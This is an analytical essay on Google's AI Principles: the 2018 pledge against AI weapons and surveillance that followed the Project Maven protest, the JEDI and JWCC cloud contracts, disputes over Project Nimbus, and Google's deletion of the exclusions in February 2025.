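# Google's AI Principles and military work: the 2018 weapons pledge, the JEDI withdrawal and the 2025 removal

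## The Maven protest and the principles of June 2018

Google's AI Principles are the company's published rules for its work on artificial intelligence. Google issued them on 7 June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a contract with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon). The first version included a promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google deleted that promise in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. How large a change this was depends on how much the 2018 wording had ruled out.

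### Project Maven and the staff protest

The contract was for Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Suchman's *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* describes the first task as labelling what appeared in the footage, a step towards software that would detect and classify objects by itself.

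Google signed its Maven contract in September 2017. Diane Greene, the head of its cloud business, later described the job in a post for Google as "low-res object identification". In a statement printed in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Google, other companies must endorse ban*, Google said the software was open-source, relied on unclassified data and flagged images for a human to review. Other accounts describe a larger job. The *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics, says Google was supplying engineering help as well as code. Gizmodo's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons* reports that internal emails mention a "Google-earth-like" surveillance system. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) interviews the journalist Katrina Manson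 about her history of the programme. She found that the Marine colonel who ran it wanted much the same thing, a digital map for war, along with the vision algorithms.

In April 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018). They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018). They asked Pichai to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy against ever building warfare technology. The signatures later passed 4,600, and at least 13 people resigned (Reuters, in Gadgets 360, *Google Bars Uses of Its Artificial Intelligence Tech in Weapons*). At the start of June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. The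 contract was small, worth $10 million according to *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*, a news-agency report on the following week's announcement.

Public accounts give little detail about how Google drafted the principles. A committee of nine employees wrote them, according to an internal email that Reuters saw, and Greene wrote that the company's leading AI researchers had helped guide the work. She also wrote that Google had seen the need for such rules when it first considered the Maven contract, though the rules appeared nine months after the contract began and two months after the staff letter. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had written to Google in March asking for a pledge against fully autonomous weapons, and on 7 June Google staff sent the campaign the finished text and thanked it for its input.

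### What the text ruled out

Pichai's post for Google begins with seven objectives. AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, respect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that accord with the other six. Under the last of these Google listed four factors for judging a likely use:

- the primary purpose of the technology, including how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful one;
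- whether the technology is unique or generally available;
- the scale of its impact;
- the nature of Google's involvement, which could mean providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer, or developing custom solutions.

The fourth factor matters a good deal for military sales. It separates a cloud service that any customer can buy from a system that Google builds for one customer, and it implies that Google is more responsible in the second case. But Google only has to weigh the four factors, none of which forbids anything.

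The prohibitions came in a separate list, under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue". It had four entries, the four exclusions:

1. Technologies that cause or are likely to cause "overall harm". Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", and would add safety constraints.
2. Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate their injury (the weapons clause).
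3. Technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" (the surveillance clause).
4. Technologies with a purpose that goes against "widely accepted principles" of human rights and international law.

Pichai then gave cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue as examples of military work that Google would continue, and promised to look actively for more. The staff had asked the company to leave the business of war, but its promise covered only one part of it. Google also did not present the exclusions as permanent. Pichai wrote that the company was willing to adapt, and the list of exclusions in the standalone document, Google's *AI Principles*, ends with the warning that "this list may evolve".

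Nearly every entry contains a qualifier, and the qualifiers decide most of the hard cases. The first in the weapons clause is "principal", which allows a technology that contributes to injuring people as long as injury is not its main purpose. A general-purpose product will almost always pass this test. If an image classifier sorts photographs for millions of customers and an air force also uses it to pick out targets, its principal purpose is still sorting photographs. The words "or implementation" tend to narrow this allowance, since they refer to what a customer actually does with the technology, whatever its designers intended. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, complained that the wording left it unclear which weapons Google meant. The clause can be read as giving up all weapons, with "principal purpose" limiting only the "other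 technologies", or as applying that limit to both. Pichai's explanation that "we are not developing AI for use in weapons" favours the first reading.

The word "facilitate" extends the clause beyond weapons themselves to things like the software that aims them. "Directly" keeps it from covering everything else that helps an army fight, though Google did not explain where the limit lies. The list of permitted work, which includes military training, gives a hint. *Relax, Google, the Robot Army Isn't Here Yet* (Harshaw, 2018) observed with some sarcasm that military training has, of course, nothing to do with injuring people. Training soldiers does facilitate injury, as the joke implies, but only indirectly, so allowing it does not contradict the clause.

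The surveillance clause is weaker than the weapons clause because it depends wholly on a standard that Google did not name. Google gave up only surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms", though some headlines reported that it had given up surveillance altogether. Bloomberg's *What Google's AI Principles Left Out* (2018) asked which norms Google meant, noting that the Chinese government watches its own citizens and that Barack Obama allegedly approved the tapping of Angela Merkel's phone. Very little surveillance would violate the clause if the norm is whatever states commonly do, but a great deal might if the norm is human rights law. Two reports of the launch, the one in Gadgets 360 and Portside's *Google Sets Limits on Its Use of AI but Allows Defense Work*, quote the clause as "internationally accepted norms of human rights", but the text that Google posted stops at "norms".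 Perhaps the reporters were working from an earlier draft. The three extra words would have tied the clause to an existing body of law.

The harm exclusion hardly works as an exclusion. "Overall" harm already means harm minus benefits, and the next sentence allows even a material risk if Google believes that the benefits substantially outweigh it. This test repeats the one in Google's first objective, so the entry adds little beyond the promise of safety constraints. The other three exclusions contain no balancing. The weapons clause rules out any project it covers, however great the benefits, which is why it mattered so much whether a given project fell under it.

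### Would the clauses have barred Maven?

Project Maven, which started the argument, is the obvious test case. On the permissive reading, Google's software found vehicles, buildings and people in video, a human analyst reviewed what it had flagged, and someone else later made any decision to strike. Paul Scharre, a former Army ranger then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Harshaw that the real military value of drones lies in persistent surveillance and that most of their missions are "just watching". If he is right, injury is not the principal purpose of software that analyzes the footage, and the link to any particular injury is indirect. The Verge's *Google pledges not to develop AI weapons* also called the work "hypothetically permitted".

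The strict reading depends on the purpose of the footage. Suchman, a professor at Lancaster University who works on the social study of technology, describes Maven's automated detection as a step "in support of weapons targeting". On this view, finding the target is part of the strike, and software that does so facilitates injury about as directly as anything other than the missile itself. The ICRAC letter, which Suchman also signed, connected Maven to "signature strikes", in which the military attacks people based on patterns in surveillance footage rather than anything they are known to have done. The ICRAC academic Peter Asaro based a second objection on the surveillance clause, telling Gizmodo that Maven's ties to drone surveillance, and potentially to targeted killing, should have led Google to reject it, "depending on how one interprets this qualification".

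Later reporting gives the strict reading some support. According to Lawfare, a Maven algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes during a live American raid whom the human screeners had missed, although more than half of its detections at that stage were wrong. Manson told Hendrix that the programme had aimed from the beginning to put AI on drones and perhaps on missiles, and that the campaigners' worries had been well founded. Neither account shows what Google's own code was doing in 2018, but both make it harder to describe Maven as simply a labour-saving tool for military analysts.

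The disagreement is over whether to judge the component Google delivered or the programme it served. The component, a detector of objects in video, probably passes, but the programme probably fails. The wording gives some support to each approach, since "purpose" can refer to the component and "implementation" to its use. On balance the permissive reading fits the words better, mainly because of "principal", since strikes were one of the military's many uses of drone video. Maven does worse on the four factors. The technology was easy to adapt to a harmful use. Google was lending its engineers, which is closer to custom work than to selling a standard tool. The Pentagon also planned to extend the project to Gorgon Stare, an airborne camera system that can watch entire towns. Only the second factor, uniqueness, counted in Google's favour, because the underlying software was open to anyone.

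A Google official told Reuters that the company would not have joined Maven had the principles existed, because the work was too close to weaponry even though its focus was non-offensive. A spokesperson quoted by Portside said more cautiously that Google likely would not take part if the project came up again, because Maven did not follow the spirit of the guidelines. Neither claimed that the wording of the principles prohibited the work. At least in this case, then, the restraint came from the company's judgement about how far to stay from what the principles prohibited, and later management could judge differently without changing the text.

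Google also kept working on Maven until the contract ran out. Abdul Rahim (2018), in *Why Project Maven is the litmus test for Google's new principles*, an article for Amnesty International, argued that if Maven contravened the principles, Google had no excuse for not cancelling at once, and if it did not, the principles had "fundamental loopholes". Greene's reply to calls to cancel was that Google Cloud "honors its contracts" and would meet its remaining obligations in a way consistent with the principles. This explains why Google did not cancel, but it does not resolve the dilemma, because if Google could finish the work consistently with the principles, the principles allow that work.

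### The critics of June 2018

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had opposed the Maven contract, called the announcement "a big win for ethical AI principles" on Twitter. In *How Good Are Google's New AI Ethics Principles* (2018), EFF was also favorable and recommended that other companies consider similar rules. But it wanted independent and transparent review, so that the public would not have to rely on the company's "internal, secret processes". It also wanted Google to confirm that its surveillance norms included the Necessary and Proportionate Principles, a set of human rights standards for state surveillance that civil-society groups had drawn up. It would have preferred that Google not build AI surveillance systems at all. EFF argued that the fourth exclusion's promise to respect "widely accepted" principles of law sidestepped the hard cases, because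 there was no settled view yet of how that law applied to AI.

Abdul Rahim asked who decides what is "widely accepted", and called on Google to cancel Maven immediately and support a total ban on fully autonomous weapons. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19, in *Google: New Guiding Principles on AI show progress*, found in the principles no definition of harm, no account of what Google would do when a harm to one group benefits another, and no answer to the problem of dual-use technology. It also noticed a gap in the surveillance clause that the others had missed. Companies often collect data for commercial reasons and the police later compel them to hand it over, which a ban on technologies meant for surveillance does little to prevent. ARTICLE 19 asked Google to cite the international standards it meant, to apply them in every country where it operates, and to give civil society a place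 in writing industry rules.

Better drafting could have met most of these complaints. In *Google's new principles on AI need to be better*, published in The Conversation, McGregor and Ng (2018) objected to the benefit-risk test itself. They argued that weighing benefits against risks is incompatible with human rights in principle, because a company may not violate the rights of a few people in order to benefit others. The fourth exclusion takes human rights out of the balance only for technologies whose *purpose* contravenes them, so a system that violates rights as a side effect is still subject to the test. International standards for business, they pointed out, cover effects as well. McGregor and Ng asked for human rights impact assessments, independent oversight, and a way for people harmed by a system to bring a claim.

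Before the principles appeared, the arms-control academics had set out their demands in the ICRAC letter, which had 1,179 signatures by 25 June. They wanted Google to terminate Maven, develop no military technology, keep users' personal data out of military operations, and support a ban on autonomous weapons. Google let the Maven contract lapse instead of terminating it, and ruled out weapons but not other military technology. The principles do not specifically address personal data in military operations or mention a ban, although DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had told a British parliamentary committee in 2016 that it supported a treaty. Asaro nonetheless praised the commitments on bias, privacy and accountability. He wanted Google to follow them with more public transparency and work with the United Nations against autonomous weapons.

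Almost all commentators asked how Google would enforce the principles. Engadget's *Can Google keep its promises on building ethical AI* (2018) noted that Pichai had not mentioned an enforcement mechanism or any penalty for breaking the rules. One Google employee told Portside that such rules would be hard to trust if only insiders interpreted them, and Peter Eckersley, EFF's chief computer scientist, proposed an independent ethics board. Faisal ali bin Jaber, who says that an American drone strike in Yemen killed his brother-in-law, wrote to Google co-founder Sergey Brin and offered to serve as an outside adviser on defence work.

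Pichai had anticipated the charge of vagueness, writing that the principles were "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", not theoretical concepts. Some critics of Maven were inclined to believe him. Lauren Weinstein, a technology blogger who had on balance opposed the project, called the text excellent and, above all, realistic in *Google's New AI Principles Are a Model for the World* (2018). The law professor Ryan Calo thought that it owed more to Bentham than to Kant, again because of its reliance on balancing, but he called it a good start and found the clear statement against violence and "totalitarian surveillance" meaningful. Even the scornful Bloomberg column conceded that Google had been explicit about weapons. Opinion inside the company was split. One employee told Gizmodo that the principles were "a hollow PR statement", while another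 said they were a good start.

Pichai's claim holds up better for some clauses than for others. The weapons clause clearly prohibited some work, such as building a missile guidance system, and the arguments concern how far it extends beyond such cases. The surveillance clause has no comparably clear application until someone specifies the norm it refers to. The principles were also hard to enforce, as Google partly admitted. Pichai said the company reserved the right to block applications that broke the rules, but the official who spoke to Reuters acknowledged that it could not track every use of its tools, some of which anyone can download for free. Greene likewise wrote that Google could not control all downstream uses. Google could therefore apply the principles much more easily to what it agreed to build for a customer than to what a customer did with a product on general sale. This distinction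 would soon matter because Google was also pursuing JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, and a representative told The Verge that it would continue to seek the parts of the work that fitted the new principles.

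## The JEDI withdrawal and the pledge in practice, 2018 to 2024

JEDI, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure contract, was the Pentagon's plan to put much of its computing on the servers of a single company. In mid-2018 the department had more than 500 separate clouds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Defense’s JEDI Cloud Program*, and its staff had trouble sharing data between them. The Pentagon wanted one system that could hold unclassified, secret and top-secret data and that troops could reach from the field. The supplier would provide storage, computing power and tools for building software. The contract was worth up to $10 billion over ten years, but the Pentagon guaranteed only $1 million and could end the contract after two years.

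### Why one supplier, and how secure

In July 2018, the Pentagon's contracting officer argued for a single JEDI supplier in a memo quoted in *Oracle America, Inc* (2018), the Government Accountability Office's ruling on a protest by Oracle. She expected better prices from one company and higher costs from managing several. She also listed AI among the technologies "fundamentally changing the character of war", and wrote that spreading data over several clouds would create security risks and make the data harder to use for machine learning. JEDI therefore involved more than storage, and Google had good reason to check it against its rules for AI.

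At an industry day in March 2018, the Pentagon's chief management officer, John Gibson, said that the JEDI programme was "truly about increasing the lethality of our department", the Pentagon's news service reported (Ferdinando 2018).

Most of the industry wanted the Pentagon to split the contract. Amazon, the favourite to win it, argued for a single award, while Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google argued against one. In its reply to a Pentagon questionnaire of November 2017, Google warned the department not to become "beholden to monolithic solutions or single cloud providers" (quoted in Judge Bruggink, 2019, *Oracle America, Inc. v. The United States*). Google raised this objection about seven months before it published its AI Principles.

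The security requirements came in two stages. To get past the first round, a bidder needed at least three existing data centres in the United States with services authorised at the "Moderate" level of FedRAMP, the federal government's security scheme for cloud products. Judge Bryson (2020) explained in *Oracle America, Inc. v. United States* that this was the Pentagon's minimum for its least sensitive information. After the award, the winner had 180 days to meet the standard for secret data and 270 days to meet the standard for top secret data, according to the trade magazine FCW (2018).

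### The decision of 8 October 2018

Google announced on 8 October, four days before the deadline, that it would not compete for the JEDI contract. In *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*, Detrick (2018) wrote that the company was "pulling its bid", but Google had never submitted one. Only Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle submitted bids.

Google gave two reasons for withdrawing from the JEDI competition in a statement quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race*. It said it "couldn’t be assured" that the contract would "align with our AI principles", and that parts of the contract were outside its government certifications. It added that it would have offered "a compelling solution for portions of" the contract if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers.

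The first reason was only that Google lacked assurance that JEDI would fit its AI Principles. Google did not say that the contract would break any of the four exclusions, and on the wording it probably would not have, because a cloud that runs payroll and email as well as weapons software does not have injury as its principal purpose. The single award helps to explain the lack of assurance. A sole supplier would host whatever the department chose to run, including military systems that did not exist yet, and would have little control over any of it. Aileen Black, who led Google's US government business, made this connection in an interview with Federal News Network (2018), saying "There is one single cloud vendor" straight after mentioning the AI Principles. She denied that the decision had anything to do with Maven.

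Parts of JEDI were also close to custom work, for which the principles implied Google bore more responsibility. The supplier had to provide dedicated infrastructure for classified data. According to Bryson, the Pentagon could get new services before they reached the commercial market, including ones that no other customer would ever be able to buy.

The certification gap alone does not seem to have prevented Google from bidding. Google's cloud had received FedRAMP Moderate authorisation, the standard Oracle failed to meet, in March 2018 (Krishnan, 2018, *Extending GCP security to U.S. government customers through FedRAMP authorization*). Black named "Level 6", the Pentagon's grade for secret data, as something Google did not have, but only Amazon had it, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Boasts of a Security Win Ahead of Pentagon Cloud Bids*. Microsoft expected to catch up early in 2019,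 bid anyway, and eventually won.

Winning the contract and then delivering on it would have been much harder for Google. It was far behind both rivals and would have had nine months to get from Moderate to top secret. Alfred Rivera, a former official at the Pentagon's information systems agency, told Federal News Network that Google had been reluctant even to consider separate infrastructure or to let the department review its code. A company in that position might well decide not to bid for commercial reasons alone.

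Google's two reasons overlapped, because employees' objections to military work had contributed to the certification gap. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reports that nine influential engineers in the cloud division refused early that year to work on an "air gap", which physically isolates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Amazon and Microsoft had used such isolation to qualify for sensitive government data, and without it Google risked losing parts of JEDI. One source told Bloomberg that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, had postponed the feature. Another said only that the engineers had got its scope reduced. The air gap was not very difficult to build and Google could have found others to do it, so the nine engineers' refusal cannot explain the whole delay. Leaving Maven may have added to the delay,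 since cloud staff had said internally that the contract was "fast-tracking" a higher authorisation.

Detrick asked why Google withdrew only in October, when the Pentagon had published its single-supplier plan in March and Google had published its principles in June. She also reported that others were asking why the principles were an obstacle to JEDI but not to Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was working on for China. *Google Drops Out of Pentagon's $10 Billion Cloud Competition* (Nix, 2018) reports that the Tech Workers Coalition, which campaigns for employees to have a say in such decisions, credited "sustained" pressure from workers. That pressure and the principles probably influenced management. But Google was giving up only a small chance of a large contract, and it said at the time that it would gladly have taken a share, so JEDI is poor evidence of what the company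 would sacrifice for the pledge.

### The charge of failing national defence

Critics in the defence world thought Google was refusing too much military work. Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary who had set up Maven, complained in June 2018 that the company was turning away from the US military while running an AI centre in Beijing. He expected the centre's results to reach the Chinese army. General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in March 2019 that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. A week after the JEDI announcement, Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon.

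Some of these critics had an interest in the matter. Bezos's company was the front-runner for JEDI. William Schneider, a former Reagan administration official, said that defence contractors' offices displayed American flags, while a visitor to Google's might find somewhere to "recharge your Fitbit". He spoke at a briefing that he said Microsoft and Oracle had funded.

Google replied to Dunford that it was not working with the Chinese military and that it was working with the Pentagon in areas including cybersecurity, recruitment and healthcare. This was true, and it refutes the charge that Google had abandoned the department. It is a weaker answer to Work, who wanted help analyzing intelligence, which Google had just stopped providing. Michael Brown, the head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, blamed weak management. Fortune (2021) reported that he told a security forum that year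 that Google's leaders had been "caught flat-footed" by protesters who were fewer than the company's own military veterans and their families.

### From JEDI to JWCC

The Pentagon awarded JEDI to Microsoft on 25 October 2019. Amazon sued within a month, alleging among other things that President Trump was biased against it, according to a court filing by Oracle. Oracle had its own case against the single award. Bruggink agreed that the Pentagon had relied on a legal exception that did not fit the contract, but he ruled against Oracle because it would have failed the security requirement anyway, and Bryson's court upheld the ruling. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI on 6 July 2021. Oracle's *Supplemental Brief for the Petitioner* (2021) cites a Pentagon notice, published the same day, for a replacement called the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC).

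JWCC had the same military purpose as JEDI and differed mainly in that several companies would share the work. In the contract, the Department of Defense asks for cloud services at every level of classification, "from the strategic level to the tactical edge". Thomas Kurian, who had succeeded Diane Greene as head of Google Cloud, wrote in November 2021 that Google would bid if the Pentagon invited it, and that much of the work would not conflict with the AI Principles. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for contracts with a combined ceiling of $9 billion.

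Google could fairly say this was consistent with its position in 2018. JWCC suppliers compete for individual orders, so Google could bid to host a logistics database and leave a targeting system to another supplier. The pledge would then apply to each order rather than to the Pentagon as a customer. That approach works only if Google knows what each order is for and the Pentagon doesn't later put the same cloud to a different use.

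Google's share of the orders has been small in dollar terms. Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) puts total orders at about $1 billion, of which Amazon had 55% and Microsoft 28%, leaving about 17% for Oracle and Google together. Google may have been selective about the work it took, but its lag in security certifications is a simpler explanation. Inside Defense's *Google gains 'FedRAMP High' cloud-services security authorization* noted that Google still trailed Amazon and Microsoft when it reached FedRAMP's "High" level. A list from about 2025 on the Pentagon's DoD Cyber Exchange site still marks a Google cloud for secret data as not authorised for operational use.

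### How Google reviewed its own projects

By the end of 2018 Google had set up three levels of review. A "responsible innovation" team made the first assessment, a group of senior experts from across the company advised on it, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases. All the reviewers worked for Google or its parent company. In March 2019 Google appointed an outside advisory council, something like the independent board that Peter Eckersley of EFF had proposed, but dissolved it little more than a week later, after staff objected to one of its members.

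The refusals that became public mostly involved civilian uses. In December 2018 Google said it would not yet sell general-purpose facial recognition to cloud customers. Reuters reported in 2021 that the cloud unit had turned down a financial firm that wanted to use AI to help make lending decisions. The clearest military example came after Google dropped the pledge. In February 2026 it left a Pentagon drone-swarm programme after an ethics review, according to company records that Bloomberg saw and The Next Web cites.

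Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) gives the fullest picture of the review system in its later years. Google carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, over twice as many as the year before, and paid particular attention to areas including government work and surveillance. In one example, reviewers applied the benefit-risk test to software that generates realistic pictures of people. They weighed the risk of deepfakes against the benefit to small businesses, then approved the technology with filters and strict testing.

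The update also says that Google Cloud gives tools to selected customers, who test them against their own AI principles. An army that did this would be applying its own standards rather than Google's. Google's account of the reviews gives a total, a method and a few chosen examples, but omits how many projects the reviewers rejected and which government customers they considered. Outsiders could not tell from it whether the weapons clause had ever stopped a sale.

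### Three disputed cases

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to Israel's government. Some employees protested that the work would help the Israeli military. In April 2024, after sit-ins at its offices, Google fired more than 50 people, according to a group representing them. Google has said that it does not direct the work at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". Like "principal purpose" in the weapons clause, this wording describes what Google intends the service for but does not address how the customer uses it.

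Later reporting made the answer harder to accept. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) recalls the paper's January 2025 finding that Google employees had rushed to give the Israeli military more access to AI tools in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. One employee warned that Israel's defence ministry might otherwise turn to Amazon. Such documents show Google staff treating the military as a customer worth keeping, though not that anyone used the tools to aim weapons. The Post's account also suggests that a cloud supplier can act on its terms of use, at least after the press reports a possible breach. When the Guardian reported in 2025 that Israel was storing mass surveillance data on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft investigated and cut off some services to a unit of the defence ministry.

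Nimbus also drew objections within Google DeepMind. In May 2024 nearly 200 of its staff, about 5% of the total, signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations. They wanted their leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, cut off any that had access to DeepMind's technology, and create a body to prevent such use in future. Time magazine, which revealed the letter that August, also reported that DeepMind's founders had secured a promise when they sold the company to Google in 2014 that its technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes.

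That condition, if Time described it correctly, was much stricter than the 2018 pledge. It ruled out all military use, whereas the AI Principles allowed most of it. Google responded to the letter by saying that it complied with the AI Principles and repeating its statement about Nimbus. This addressed the charge that it had broken the 2018 rules, but not what had become of the earlier promise.

The most specific allegation comes from a confidential complaint that a former employee filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in August 2025, which the Post reported on the following February. According to documents in the complaint, someone using an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google's cloud division in July 2024 for help making Gemini identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial video. The customer's name matched that of an employee of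 CloudEx, an Israeli technology firm that the complaint describes as a military contractor. Google's staff made suggestions and ran internal tests, and the customer later said the problem had resolved itself. The complaint links the footage to operations in Gaza but cites no specific evidence for this.

The former employee told the Post that Google's ethics reviews were generally "robust", and that Israel was the exception. The legal argument is that Google misled investors by acting against AI Principles it had repeated in federal filings. Google denies any breach. It says it gave the standard help-desk information it would give any customer, and that the account was spending less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI products, too little for "any meaningful usage".

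The point about spending is less conclusive than Google suggests. The Post noted that one Google video service tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and then for 15 cents a minute. At that price, $200 buys about 22 hours of footage on top of the free allowance, though the complaint concerns Gemini, whose price may differ. The weapons clause also had no minimum size. Google's better defence is that answering a routine question about a general product is different from building a targeting system. Even so, the task was close to the Maven work, which had led thousands of employees to protest and which a Google official said the company would not have taken on under the principles. If the documents are accurate, a support desk handled the task in a few messages.

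The SEC declined to comment. It does not publish complaints and has no duty to investigate each one. No outcome has become public. The former employee filed this complaint after Google had deleted the two clauses it allegedly broke.

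## The February 2025 revision

The AI Principles page still listed the four exclusions on 30 January 2025, according to an Internet Archive copy that Tiku and De Vynck consulted for the Washington Post (*Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*). Google had removed them by 4 February. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported the same change from screenshots of the older page (*Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*).

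Google did not announce the deletion. When reporters asked about it, spokespeople referred them to a post published the same day by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, Google's senior vice-president for technology and society. AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the post "made no mention of the promises". A spokesperson declined to answer the Washington Post's specific questions about weapons and surveillance.

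Most of Google's *Responsible AI* post covers an annual report on the company's safety work and an update to its framework for handling dangerous abilities in new models. The new AI Principles come third, under three headings: "bold innovation", "responsible development and deployment" and "collaborative progress, together". The post does not mention that Google had ever ruled out weapons. Pichai's original 2018 post stayed online with the exclusions intact, under a note that Google had "made updates" and a pointer to the new version.

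### The two texts compared

| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy them, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is injury | No mention |
| Surveillance | Google will not build technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No mention |
| International law and human rights | Google will not build technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Oversight, due diligence and feedback should align with the same principles |
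| Overall harm | Excluded, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Testing, monitoring and safeguards to "mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes" |
| Benefit-risk test | Proceed where likely benefits "substantially exceed" foreseeable risks | Proceed where they "substantially outweigh" them |
| General-purpose or custom work | One of four factors for judging a use | Not in the principles, but the accompanying post keeps the question |

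The loss of the harm exclusion matters little because it was already subject to the benefit-risk test, which survives almost word for word. The treatment of human rights changed more. In 2018 Google named a class of technology that it would not build, whereas in 2025 it promised procedures meant to align its work with the user's goals, social responsibility, and "widely accepted principles" of human rights and international law. The text does not rank these, and a military or police customer's goals may be what threatens human rights.

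The new wording is broader in one respect. The old exclusion covered only technologies whose *purpose* violated human rights, a limit that McGregor and Ng had criticised in 2018 and that the new sentence does not have. In their post, Hassabis and Manyika stated the commitment more firmly than the principles do, writing that Google's work would "stay consistent with" international law and human rights.

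The four factors disappeared from the principles. The post keeps the question of whether a project needs "bespoke research and development" or relies on "general purpose, widely-available technology", which combines two of the 2018 factors, Google's involvement and the uniqueness of the technology. Hassabis and Manyika did not say which answer would count against a project. Nothing replaced the first 2018 factor, how easily someone could adapt a technology to a harmful use.

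### Banning and weighing

Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) lists "target generation software that is designed to speed up the decision to kill" among the products Google could now sell. Suppose an allied air force asks Google to build such a system and has good evidence that it would cut civilian deaths by a third, because tired analysts make more mistakes than the software does. Under the 2018 rules, Google would have to refuse even if it believed the evidence, because the software's main purpose is to pick out what to strike, which directly facilitates injury. Under the 2025 rules, Google would weigh the evidence of lives saved against the risks of error and misuse, and could accept the job if the balance was good enough.

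A ban guards against the mistakes Google's reviewers are likely to make, since they work for the company that would earn the money and rely for information on a customer that keeps much of it secret. A perfectly informed and impartial reviewer would do better without the ban, because it sometimes forbids a project that would save lives. Outsiders can also check a ban more easily. Anyone who had discovered Google building targeting software in 2019 could have said that it had broken its word. To say so today, they would have to know how Google had estimated the benefits.

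The revision changed nothing for most military sales. Google could already consider hosting an army's payroll, for example, before February 2025. The revision affected only work that one of the exclusions had covered, so Google's reasons for the change have to be judged on that work.

### Google's reasons

Hassabis and Manyika began by writing that billions of people use AI and that it is becoming as pervasive as mobile phones and the internet. In an interview for Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), Hassabis likewise said that the state of large language models had changed. But a technology that people use for everything hardly has a principal purpose, and the weapons clause already let Google sell such a technology to an army. The clause still blocked systems made to hurt people or to directly help in doing so, and the popularity of chatbots is no reason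 to start making those.

A better version of this argument is that once a model is on sale to everyone, some customer will eventually use it in a weapon, and a company with a published ban will have to answer for uses it cannot see. That would have been a good reason to rewrite the clause so that it plainly covered only what Google itself builds or adapts for a customer, but it does not require deleting the clause.

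The post's next reason is that common standards now exist. The G7, the International Organization for Standardization and several democracies have published frameworks for AI, and Google bases its own progress report on one from NIST, the US standards institute. These frameworks mostly help organisations manage risk rather than tell them what not to build. There was little to rely on for military uses. *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work*, an article from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI that supports the revision, concedes that "no widely accepted global framework governs uses of AI in combat". Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons* recalls an April 2024 conference in Vienna at which European ministers and campaigners complained that a few powerful states, including the United States, Britain and Israel, were holding up binding rules on AI weapons.

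Hassabis seemed to share some of this pessimism. Ten days after the post, Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reported his view that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that such agreement was getting harder to reach. If suitable standards had existed, Google could have named them in the surveillance clause instead of deleting it.

Only the last reason bears directly on military work. Hassabis and Manyika described a "global competition" for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win, and called on companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI that "supports national security". Google could already do much of this under the 2018 text, and had returned to Pentagon cloud work while it was in force. Competition with China is therefore a reason to delete the weapons clause only if democracies need Google's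 help with weapons or the software that aims them, a serious position that the post does not state.

The argument from democracy is even weaker for the other exclusions. Hassabis and Manyika wanted AI development "guided by core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". A government with those values should not need surveillance that violates international norms, or technology whose purpose is contrary to human rights.

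Late in 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril, and Anthropic with the defence contractor Palantir, which left Google "an outlier among leading AI developers", in the words of Tiku and De Vynck. The pledge now put Google at a greater disadvantage, but it mattered less to the Pentagon, which could buy elsewhere. The national-security case for dropping it was therefore, if anything, weaker than in 2018.

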